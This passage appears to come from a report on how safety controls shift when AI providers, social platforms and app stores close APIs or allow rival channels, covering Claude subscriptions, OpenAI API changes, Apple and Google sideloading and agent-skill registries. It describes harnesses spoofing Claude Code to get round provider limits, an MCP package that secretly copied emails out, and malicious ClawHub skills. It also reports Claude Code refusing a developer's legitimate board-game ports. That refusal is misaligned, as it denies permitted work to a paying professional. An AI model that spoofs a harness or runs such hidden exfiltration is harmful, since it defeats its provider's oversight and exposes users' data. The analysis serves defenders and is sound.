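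Forcing providers to be open has a drawback in this model too. In the bottom row, the incumbent could not keep the deployer under full openness, so it would switch to Harvest and raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1, even though the incumbent's model would be easier to adapt.

Xu and colleagues don't include safety controls, but their equation can be extended to show how much inconvenience a provider can impose on deployers who are locked in. If the incumbent in the middle row reduces its openness further, to 0.20, first-period use is 1.5 and the benefit of experience is 0.315. In the second period, a new control could then raise the deployer's cost of adapting the incumbent's model by almost 10% (1.315 ÷ 1.20 = 1.096) before the rival's model became the better choice. The bank might accept an identity check on those terms, but the bicycle shop would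 have little reason to, because it has almost no experience to lose.

Xu and colleagues' model assumes that the two providers' AI models are equally capable and that the deployer doesn't plan ahead. If the rival's AI model were much better, experience might not be enough to keep the deployer. The basic version also assumes that none of the experience carries over to another AI model. When Xu and colleagues relax that assumption, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the deployer. Developers make more of their experience portable when they write tests and tools that work with any AI model, and routers encourage this. Providers can respond with restrictions, such as Anthropic's limits on using flat-rate subscriptions in third-party harnesses.

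### A buyer that refused usage limits

The Pentagon objected openly to Anthropic's controls. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then penalised Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, whereas an ordinary business that disliked the rules could only have gone elsewhere. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a danger to security. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. On October 13, Anthropic asked the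 full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

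## What happened to controls when platforms withdrew or narrowed their APIs

A platform can also end its relationship with developers. When it closes an API or attaches new conditions, the programs that depend on it have to change or shut down, and some of those programs exist to protect people. For each case below, we consider what the platform withdrew, what reason it gave, and which controls became stronger or were lost.

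### Friends' data on Facebook

Before 2014, someone who installed a Facebook app could give it their friends' birthdays, locations and likes without the friends knowing. In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would get data only about people who had installed them. It also began reviewing apps that requested more than a few basic details. Existing apps had a year to comply. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said people were often surprised to find that a friend had shared their data with an app.

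The researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data under the old rules. About 300,000 people installed his personality quiz, and Facebook later estimated that the quiz might have gathered data on as many as 87 million. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. When Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015, it demanded that both delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. Closing the API stopped apps from collecting more of this data but did not remove existing copies, much as a model's maker can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

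In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica might still have Facebook users' data. Facebook then restricted what apps could read from groups, events and pages, and investigated apps that had held a lot of data under the old rules. By September 2019, it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers.

Facebook gained much stronger control over who could collect its users' data, but outsiders lost some of their ability to study Facebook. Netvizz, a free tool that researchers used to collect posts from public pages, lost its access under the new review rules.

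Facebook probably had motives besides privacy for controlling access, since a company can use the same controls to exclude careless developers and competitors. Internal emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 showed that in January 2013 Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine, Twitter's video app, from Facebook's friend data.

### Twitter and Reddit start charging

In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, said scammers were using it to run bots, and that a fee of about $100 a month with an identity check would deter them.

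Twitter's new free tier let a program publish 1,500 posts a month but read almost nothing. For $100 a month, it could read 10,000. A small spam bot could therefore keep posting for free, while a program that looked for spam or abuse had to pay. A tool that screened posts for 1,000 people, each receiving 100 a day, would need to read 3 million a month, or 300 times the $100 plan's limit. Larger plans reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

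Block Party, which hid abusive replies for people facing harassment, suspended its Twitter service at the end of May. Botometer, a university tool for spotting automated accounts, could no longer check live accounts and relied on old data. Academics could no longer collect 10 million posts a month for free. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that September, researchers reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of the platform.

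Charging for access may have deterred some large bot operators, but Twitter published no figures showing how many. It had also removed one of the tools outsiders would have used to check.

In July 2023, Reddit began charging heavy users of its API $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit shouldn't give valuable data to the world's largest companies for free, and that it couldn't keep subsidising commercial apps. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month. Its developer calculated that the new pricing would cost about $20 million a year and shut the app down.

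Unpaid volunteers moderate most of Reddit, and many of them worked on their phones with apps such as Apollo because they found Reddit's own app inadequate. Thousands of communities closed temporarily to protest Reddit's API charges. Reddit exempted moderation tools and non-commercial accessibility apps from the charges. It had also cut off Pushshift, an archive where moderators could look up a user's deleted comments. It later restored access for approved moderators, but most researchers still had none.

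The exemptions didn't prevent the closure of BotDefense, a volunteer project that banned spam bots from thousands of communities. Its maintainers announced in July that they were shutting it down, partly because so many of the people who helped run it had left. Exempting a program from a fee doesn't stop its volunteers from leaving if they think the platform has treated them badly.

### The end of Perspective

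Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is itself a safety control. Since 2017, it has scored comments for "toxicity", meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. News sites used it to moderate comments. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to test their models' output or clean training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

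Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says this is because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw isn't offering direct help with moving to another service.

The explanation is plausible, because a general language model can also judge whether a comment is abusive. But using one usually costs money or requires setup by the forum's owner. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, people are advised to use its AI and automation features instead. One community manager there had no other tool for detecting toxic comments.

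*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter training data in 29. The review also found serious faults in the API. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so the same text could get a different score later. When other researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Perspective also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

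So people are losing a flawed control, and some may replace it with a better one. Hartmann and colleagues consider several candidates:

- **Detoxify** is open source but covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Its makers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and has 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it, and users would again depend on one company.
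- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are open-weight models that judge text against a policy written by the user.

With a model of the last kind, the forum's owner decides what counts as abuse. A support group for gay teenagers could allow words that Perspective would have flagged, and a forum that welcomes harassment could write a policy that permits it. Perspective never forced such a forum to remove anything, so the larger loss is a shared measure that outsiders could apply to both forums. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so people can compare new tools with it after the service closes.

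### What OpenAI gave back to developers

Closing an API can also give developers more control. OpenAI's Assistants API stored conversations and managed the steps an agent took to answer a message. OpenAI announced the API's deprecation in August 2025 and shut it down on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* describes the replacement, the Responses API, as simpler and better performing, with added features such as web search.

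Under the old system, a "thread" held the messages and a "run" processed them on OpenAI's servers. If the bicycle parts shop's agent needed to look up an order, the run paused while the shop's software fetched it, then continued. With the Responses API, the shop's code manages this loop, including how to handle a requested tool call, whether to retry after a failure, and how much of the earlier conversation to send next time. The shop could add a check at any of these points or leave one out by mistake.

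The shop can also choose where to keep the conversation. OpenAI stores each response for 30 days by default, but the shop can switch this off. A separate "conversation" object has no 30-day limit. If the shop keeps the history itself, OpenAI returns the model's reasoning encrypted. The shop can send it back with the next request but can't read it, so the shop's own monitor can't check the reasoning for signs that the model has followed a hidden instruction.

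Switching off storage doesn't switch off OpenAI's separate abuse-monitoring logs. But customers approved for zero data retention gain more from the move to the Responses API, which can run without keeping their threads. Under the Assistants API, those threads could still remain on OpenAI's servers. The move improves privacy and leaves OpenAI with less to examine if someone later reports misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

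Fifteen days after closing the Assistants API, OpenAI again offered to run the agent loop for developers. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) presented a service that runs the harness from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on the company's servers. OpenAI charges only its usual fees for tokens and tools.

| | Assistants API (closed) | Responses API | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the conversation | OpenAI | OpenAI or the developer | OpenAI |
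| Who manages the tool loop | OpenAI | Mostly the developer's code | OpenAI |
| Who runs the developer's own functions | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Can it qualify for zero data retention? | No | Yes | No |

A developer using the Agents API can still choose whether the agent runs commands in OpenAI's sandbox, in a partner's, or on the developer's own machine. OpenAI's *Architecture* explains that on the developer's machine, a small program called an executor carries out the harness's commands without passing each one through the application. A check in the application would therefore miss those commands, so the developer has to limit what the machine can reach, for example by storing customer lists elsewhere.

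OpenAI has thus moved the same control in both directions within a month. Developers who want to inspect every step can use the Responses API, and those who would rather not build a harness can use the Agents API. Many small firms will probably choose the Agents API because it takes less work. OpenAI would then run more of the loop than the end of the Assistants API suggested.

### Agent Builder, Evals and fine-tuning

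In October 2025, OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual editor in which people designed an agent by connecting boxes. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) shows boxes for guardrails, which could hide personal information or detect attempts to get past a model's refusals, and boxes for user approval. Someone who couldn't program could see where the agent would stop and ask for permission. A related product, Evals, let developers test an agent repeatedly and grade the results.

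On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals and Agent Builder on November 30. It did not explain the decision in its notices, but it recommended that Evals users move to Promptfoo, a testing tool. For Agent Builder users, it recommended either its Agents SDK, which requires programming, or Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, which don't but are available only on business, enterprise and education plans.

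Most of the controls still exist, but customers have to set them up again. The guardrails are open source and work without Agent Builder. An approval step is easier to lose, particularly if a customer didn't export the agent's code in time and has to rebuild the agent from notes. In *Migrate from Agent Builder*, OpenAI advises customers to recheck permissions and safeguards, and to test whether rejected actions have any effect. A customer who tests only the agent's answers could miss that it no longer waits for approval.

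Agent instructions have moved even more often. OpenAI told Assistants users to copy their instructions into reusable prompts, which it stored centrally. It then announced that it would discontinue those prompts, almost three months before the Assistants API closed. The prompts also shut down on November 30, and developers now keep the instructions in their own code. A safety instruction could have been lost in either move.

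OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones won't be able to start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Without fine-tuning, customers will find it harder to weaken the refusals in OpenAI's models. But developers who need a specially trained model may move to open weights, where no provider checks the training data. The effect on safety depends on how many do.

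OpenAI retires old models, usually with at least six months' notice for generally available ones, though it can act faster for safety reasons. Its customers then have to use newer models with newer safeguards. Retiring models gives a hosted provider a regular opportunity to strengthen its controls, while someone running a downloaded model can keep the same version indefinitely.

### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

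Anthropic's dispute with its customers was more about the harness than the model. Claude Code, its own harness for programmers, comes with subscriptions that cost up to $200 a month. One programmer quoted by VentureBeat said a heavy user could get work from it that would cost more than $1,000 at API prices. OpenCode, an open-source harness, gave people the same discount by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

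In January 2026, Anthropic blocked this disguise. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, gave technical instability as the main reason. He said outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and users blamed Claude for the errors. The new filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic began restoring them. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block "very customer hostile", but another developer thought it gentle because Anthropic could have closed users' accounts or billed them.

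Dax Raad, OpenCode's creator, announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions inside OpenCode.

In February, Anthropic put the restriction in writing. Moltis, another agent project, quotes wording that limited subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* currently bars outside developers from offering a Claude login in their products or sending users' requests through subscription credentials without permission.

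On April 4, Anthropic switched to usage-based charges for OpenClaw and other outside harnesses. It offered customers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. In its email, Anthropic mentioned limited capacity and the need to put its main products first. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who relied on OpenClaw put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

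In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses. Many subscribers saw this as a new limit rather than a concession. Some replied that they were moving to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

The credit was due to begin on June 15. Anthropic suspended the plan about two hours after announcing the start, according to *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, Anthropic stated that use of its Agent SDK and third-party apps would still count against subscription limits.

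That didn't restore the old arrangement for everyone. On July 6, a blogger who logged in to Pi, another outside harness, got a warning that Anthropic would charge by the token, as Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes. Both accounts may be true if subscriptions covered apps built on Anthropic's SDK but not harnesses that connected in other ways.

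On October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers can spend the credits on agents that use an API key.

Anthropic's stated reasons were reliability and capacity, not misuse. They are believable, since an agent that runs all night uses far more computing than a person typing questions. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping programmers inside its own product. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic had cut off other companies before, including the coding tool Windsurf, which lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025 with less than a week's notice.

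The restrictions nevertheless affected safety controls. Anthropic got better at checking which harness a subscriber was using, and the subscription discount gave programmers a reason to stay with Claude Code and its permission system. But anyone willing to pay API prices could still run Claude in another harness, and Anthropic's filters no longer applied to programmers who switched to Codex or an open-weight model.

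### Same model, different harness

A programmer who switches from Claude Code to another harness but continues to use Claude keeps Anthropic's own controls but depends on the new harness for sandboxing, tool permissions and approval steps. Instructions that Claude Code added to the prompt may also disappear.

In late October 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for its Opus 5.5 model to discourage people from copying existing games. Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, confirmed the change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. The stated aim was to prevent copyright infringement. A harness with a different prompt would not include those sentences unless its developer or Anthropic added them, although the usage policy would still forbid the infringement.

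The rule also shows how unreliable a control in a prompt can be. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude Code kept doing this work after the rule reportedly arrived, and began to refuse only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects. The developer wanted a way for professionals to verify themselves. Refusals like these give honest users a reason to switch to another harness, and switching would also remove the rule for people who copy games illegally.

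A developer who tries to keep every control can still lose one when moving to another SDK. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a "callback" is code that runs when the agent tries to use a tool, and it can block the action. OpenAI warns that callbacks in its SDK mainly report what is happening. Suppose the bicycle shop has a callback that stops any email containing the customer list. If its programmer copies it over as an ordinary callback, the new version may record the email without stopping it. To keep blocking these emails, the shop would need to turn the callback into a guardrail or an approval step.

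OpenAI lets developers run a guardrail before the main agent starts or at the same time. Running them together gives faster answers, but the agent may begin work before the guardrail detects a problem.

Programmers have also done the reverse and kept Claude Code while replacing Claude. In July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, explained how to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and promised to reset users' allowances if Anthropic blocked the method. 冬梅 (2026), in *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷*, reports that the developer Alex Getman built a version that used a program on the user's computer to redirect Claude Code's requests to another model. Anthropic suspended Getman's account in August, the heads of the two products argued in public, and OpenAI reset the allowances.

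Getman's version kept Claude Code's tools and permissions, so the agent still asked before doing certain things. But the refusals and filters now came from whichever company supplied the model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that people use other models this way to save money.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Reason given | What became stronger | What people lost |
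|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Privacy | Facebook's review of apps | Tools for outside research |
| Twitter | Bots and scams | Charges for reading posts in bulk | Block Party's filtering, live bot checks, research |
| Reddit | Cost and the value of its data | Reddit's control over bulk data | Moderators' apps, BotDefense |
| Perspective | Less demand | Forums' freedom to define abuse | A free, shared measure |
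| Assistants API | Simplicity and performance | Developers' control of the tool loop | Some of OpenAI's stored conversations |
| Agent Builder and Evals | None in the notices | Nothing obvious | Ready-made approval steps and tests |
| Claude subscriptions | Instability, then capacity | Anthropic's check on harnesses | Anthropic's filters, for users who left |

These cases are included because they are well known, and people mostly remember API closures that made somebody angry. The list would miss a platform that closed an unused API and harmed nobody, so readers can use these cases to understand how controls get lost, but not to estimate how often it happens.

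In several of these cases, the people who lost a control had little say in the decision. Researchers studying Facebook, harassment victims on Twitter and moderators on Reddit all relied on access that served the platform's users but brought the platform little or no direct income. Reddit's exemptions show that a platform can protect such tools, and exemptions cost much less than making everyone's access free. A company that withdraws an AI service could similarly list the safety features customers will lose and keep those features running until a replacement works.

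Developers who lost access to a social network couldn't replace it with another, whereas those who lost access to an AI model could switch to a similar one. Block Party couldn't protect people on Twitter by connecting to another network, because the abuse was on Twitter. Similarly, a company that wanted Facebook users' private data couldn't get it from a competitor. But OpenCode's users could get a similar model from OpenAI, and so could a fraudster whom Anthropic had banned. Closing access to an AI model therefore stops much less harmful activity than closing access to a social network's data, unless the model can do something that its rivals can't.

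## What happened to app review when rival stores were allowed

In most countries, developers whose apps Apple rejects from its App Store can't reach iPhone owners through another store. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act has made Apple allow other companies' stores on the iPhone since 2024. Apple then had to decide which of its checks would still apply to apps sold in those stores. Its choices are the closest thing to a test of what happens to safety controls when developers can bypass the company that runs them.

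### How app review works

Suppose the bicycle parts shop wants to put an ordering app in Apple's App Store. The process has five main steps:

1. *Developer identity.* The shop enrols with Apple and has to give accurate information about itself.
2. *Automated scan.* Apple's software looks for malware, similarities to other apps, and suspicious changes in updates.
3. *Human check.* A reviewer tries the app. The shop supplies a demonstration account and keeps its servers running so that everything works.
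4. *Rules.* The reviewer compares the app with Apple's guidelines, which cover content, privacy, payments and much else.
5. *Removal.* Apple can take the app down later, and can close the shop's developer account.

According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the company reviewed 9,100,620 submissions that year and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. Developers can fix an app and try again, and Apple eventually approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions. These are Apple's own figures, and one submission can break several rules:

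| Section of Apple's guidelines | Examples of what it covers | Rejections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Crashes, unfinished apps, hidden features, malware | 1,354,418 |
| Legal | Privacy, copyright, gambling | 495,673 |
| Design | Copycats, spam, apps that do very little | 415,532 |
| Business | Payments and subscriptions | 283,820 |
| Safety | Offensive content, physical harm | 151,159 |

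Much of app review is therefore quality control. Apple also removed 166,899 apps from the store. It removed 90,608 of these for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps, which leaves about 4,000 for all other reasons, including 360 for sexual and pornographic content.

Some developers pass review with a harmless app and change it afterwards. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle or calculator that later becomes a tool for financial fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this in 2025. It also rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments and closed about 193,000 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud.

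Google has a similar process for its store, Google Play. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and rechecks apps later, with human reviewers using AI models to find malicious patterns. In 2025 it blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from the store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

Both companies' figures cover what they caught but omit the number of harmful apps that reviewers missed. Outsiders kept finding nudification apps in both stores.

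A company that can remove apps also gets demands from governments to remove them. Apple took down 2,045 apps in response to government demands in 2025, and 1,213 of those demands came from Russia. Apple removes these apps only in the country that made the demand, but people there may have no other way to install them.

### Which rules Apple kept for every app

The Digital Markets Act lets Apple protect the integrity of its phones and operating system, as long as its measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple does this through a narrower review called notarisation. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes it as a baseline check, partly automated and partly human, that applies however an app is distributed.

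Developers choose which review they want, as Apple's *App Store Connect Help* explains. An app that passes the full review can be sold in the App Store and elsewhere. An app that passes only notarisation cannot go into the App Store.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* mark the rules that notarisation includes. The main ones divide as follows:

| Rules for every iPhone app | Rules for Apple's own store only |
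|---|---|
| No malware | No pornography |
| Accurate information about the developer | No hateful or gratuitously violent content |
| No hidden features or false descriptions | Moderation of what users post |
| Consent before collecting or sharing personal data | No illegal file sharing |
| No encouragement of physical harm | Licences and other conditions for gambling |
| No impersonation of other apps | Apple's rules on payments inside apps |

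Apple's checks on apps in rival stores cover more than technical rules. Apple won't notarise an app that claims to take X-rays with a phone's sensors, for example, because the false result could hurt somebody. But its rule against encouraging people to use illegal drugs applies only in the App Store.

Notarisation also covers only some of Apple's rules for chatbots. An app in the App Store that offers chatbots must have a way to filter objectionable material, let users report it, and block abusive users, but Apple doesn't mark that rule as part of notarisation. Notarisation does cover the rules that require an age restriction for software above the app's age rating, and the user's consent before the app shares data with an individual chatbot. Apple also requires every app to get permission before sending someone's personal data to another company's AI. An AI companion sold outside the App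 Store therefore has to follow Apple's privacy rules, but Apple leaves content filtering largely to others.

Apple's *About alternative app distribution* warns that apps from outside its store may offer pornography, hate speech or weapons, and that each distributor reviews apps under its own policies. Apple has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of rival stores, though its guidelines do show that the rules differ. Parents can still block these apps with the phone's age restrictions, because Apple treats them as unrated.

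Apple also decides who can open a store. Its *Getting started as an alternative app marketplace in the European Union* tells operators they need content guidelines, moderation and measures against fraud. Since October 2026, a company has been able to qualify in any of several ways, such as being publicly traded, passing a financial audit, or providing a bank guarantee of $1 million. These conditions mostly test whether the operator is an established organisation, so a listed company could qualify even if it ran its store carelessly.

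Apple takes 5% of digital sales in apps distributed outside its store, compared with a standard 26% when a customer pays through Apple's own system inside it. It therefore earns less for policing an outside app, but malware on an iPhone would damage Apple's reputation whichever store the malware came from.

### Hot Tub and iTorrent

In February 2025 a rival store called AltStore PAL released Hot Tub, a pornography app, for iPhones in the EU. Apple's content rules would have kept it out of the App Store. Newsday reported that AltStore PAL advertised it as "the world's 1st Apple-approved porn app". Apple replied that it didn't approve of the app and would never offer it in its own store, but that the European Commission required it to allow the distribution. Apple added that apps like this created safety risks, especially for children (MacRumors, *Apple Says It Doesn't Approve of EU Porn App*,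 2025).

Apple and AltStore PAL were using "approved" in different senses. Apple had notarised the app, meaning it met Apple's baseline for security, privacy and accuracy, but notarisation doesn't cover whether pornography is acceptable. That decision had passed from Apple to AltStore PAL, which had its own reasons for carrying the app and was more permissive.

iTorrent, a program for downloading files from other people's computers, was also available through AltStore PAL. In August 2025 it stopped being available there. 9to5Mac's *Torrent app unavailable at AltStore PAL following apparent notarization revocation by Apple* explains that when Apple revokes an app's notarisation, it blocks both distribution and use, even if the app came from another company's store.

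Apple at first gave no public reason for revoking a torrent client's EU distribution rights. A day after TorrentFreak published *Apple Revokes EU Distribution Rights for Torrent Client*, Apple told the site that it had acted to comply with sanctions-related rules. The developer reportedly had a Russian developer account. Apple's statement did not mention malware or file sharing.

Apple can block an app almost completely even when it isn't the one selling it. It used that power against iTorrent for a reason that had little to do with the phone's security, and it could do so because it knew who the developer was. Users couldn't avoid the decision by switching stores, because every authorised store depends on Apple's notarisation.

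### Android's move from open installation to identity checks

Android phones have always let people install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). Google didn't review those apps' content, but it built a malware scanner, Play Protect, into phones that come with its services. In 2025 Play Protect found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, by Google's count. A related feature blocks apps that come from a web browser or messaging app and ask for permissions often used in financial fraud. Google says this feature stopped 266 million risky installations that year.

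A scanner has to recognise each new malicious app, while its developer can make another. Google therefore decided to identify the developers. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) explained the decision by citing Google's analysis, which had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Forsythe, the Google executive responsible for app safety on Android, hoped that verification would stop malicious developers from hiding behind anonymity.

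The new rules require developers to prove their identity to Google and register each app, even if they never use Google Play. The requirement applies to certified devices, the phones that ship with Google's services. These make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, cited in The Hacker News (2026). Developers therefore can't avoid the check just by targeting phones from other makers.

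Google is introducing it in stages:

- In March 2026 Google opened verification to all developers.
- On September 30 the rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, as Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reported. They began with seven participating stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi.
- In January 2027 Google will start applying them in every country. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that they will spread over several months from those seven stores to all other sources, including apps that people download directly.

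Developers have already registered millions of apps, which Google says account for over 99% of Android installations. That figure suggests few ordinary users will notice the change, but it doesn't measure safety, because a registered developer can still make a harmful app and malware may be concentrated in the remaining installations.

People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes it as many steps with a 24-hour wait. The delay makes most sense as a defence against telephone scams, because a caller who has frightened someone into installing a fake banking app would have to keep them frightened, and away from sceptical relatives, until the next day.

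Critics object that Google is making itself the gatekeeper for software it doesn't distribute. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, complains that developers will have to pay a fee, accept Google's terms, show government identification, and list all their apps. It argues that people bought Android phones because they could run whatever they liked, and that the rules leave them dependent on Google's judgement.

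Google has made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can use an account with no fee or government ID and share an app with up to 50 devices, and the advanced flow remains for everybody else. The campaign's claim that Google will irrevocably block the right to choose software is therefore too strong. But a volunteer whose app has 3,000 users is well over the limit and has to either give Google a name and identification or ask each new user to wait a day, which many won't bother to do.

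The stronger objection is that the register could later be used for more than stopping malware. The iTorrent case shows that a phone maker can enforce unrelated rules once it knows who made an app and can block it. Google has presented verification as a check on identity, not content, but a government that dislikes a developer's apps could still ask Google to block that developer, much as Russia does with Apple.

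### Where each check ended up

| Control | iPhone apps from outside Apple's store, in the EU | Android apps from outside Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Apple checks it | Google is introducing a check |
| Malware | Apple checks before installation and can block the app later | Play Protect scans the phone |
| Privacy and accurate descriptions | Apple checks them | Mostly up to the other store |
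| Pornography and offensive content | Up to the other store | Up to the other store |
| Age limits | The phone can block unrated apps | Up to the store and parental controls |

This broadly supports the idea that rival stores weaken content rules while malware and identity checks move down to the operating system. But Apple also kept checks on privacy and accuracy. Rival stores can still write their own content rules, and one that wanted to attract families could make them stricter than Apple's.

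The iPhone case doesn't show whether a platform would give up content rules by choice, because the law left Apple little room to keep them outside its own store. Apple's statement about Hot Tub suggests that it would have preferred to keep them. Google arrived at roughly the same arrangement on Android by choice, since it was under no such legal order when it built Play Protect. It policed malware everywhere but content only in its own store, and later added identity checks.

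Phone makers also have more incentive to screen for malware than for objectionable content. Malware can harm any phone owner and make the whole device seem unsafe, which hurts the phone maker too. Someone who installs a pornography app usually meant to, and is unlikely to blame the phone. A nudification app harms people other than the phone's owner, and it could be free of malware, accurately described and published by a verified developer.

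### Review in ChatGPT's stores

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024. It offers custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, which people make by adding instructions, files or connections to other services. Builders had to confirm their name or a website before publishing. OpenAI used automated checks, human review and user reports to enforce its rules.

One of those rules banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. Within days of the store's opening, the news site Quartz searched it for "girlfriend" and found at least eight such GPTs.

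Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). They built a program that found GPTs in the store, sent them requests designed to provoke violations of OpenAI's policies, and had a language model judge the answers. It tested 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and 58.7% violated the policies. Violations are likely in those subjects, so the rate for the whole store is probably lower.

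The researchers also found that much of this behaviour came from OpenAI's underlying models rather than from what the builders had added. If ordinary ChatGPT will write a student's essay, a GPT for students probably will too. Rejecting that GPT would do little good, because the student could ask ChatGPT directly. In these cases the control that needed fixing was in the model, which reviewing GPTs does not change.

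In December 2025, OpenAI began accepting apps for its newer directory. These apps connect ChatGPT to outside services, such as a shop or a design program, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an assistant call tools on somebody else's server. OpenAI checks who the developer is and tests the app. Developers must also label whether each tool only reads data or can change something. After approval, OpenAI locks the tools' names and descriptions, so a developer who wants to change them must resubmit the app.

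That last rule resembles Apple's checks on updates, but it covers less. If the bicycle shop installs an approved tool called "track parcel", its developer could change the program on the server to save every customer's address. As long as the name and description stayed the same, the tool would look the same to ChatGPT.

Anthropic also reviews the connectors in Claude's official directory. Its policy barred tools that transfer money or carry out financial transactions for users, a limit on what an agent can do that resembles a content rule in an app store. Both companies also let people connect their assistants to MCP servers outside the directories. This is equivalent to sideloading, and the person who adds the server has to decide whether to trust it.

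In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security examined postmark-mcp, a free package that let agents send email and imitated a product of the email company Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked normally, but the next one added a line that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. If the bicycle shop had used it, every order confirmation would also have gone to a stranger, and an employee approving each email would have seen nothing wrong. The package was on npm, a general code registry where publishers don't need an assistant company's approval.

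### ClawHub

Open registries of agent skills have had the worst recorded problems. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent uses to do a task. In early 2026, almost anyone could publish on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, because the main requirement was a GitHub account at least one week old.

Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign. Many had professional documentation and looked like useful tools for cryptocurrency or YouTube. Their instructions began with a step to install other software, which on a Mac stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

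Snyk, another security firm, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry that month. It found at least one critical security problem in 534 of them (13.4%), and its human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. The 534 include skills that were careless rather than malicious, such as one that exposes a password by mistake. The two firms used different samples and definitions. The confirmed payloads amount to nearly one for every 50 skills scanned, and users of these skills give their agents access to email and files.

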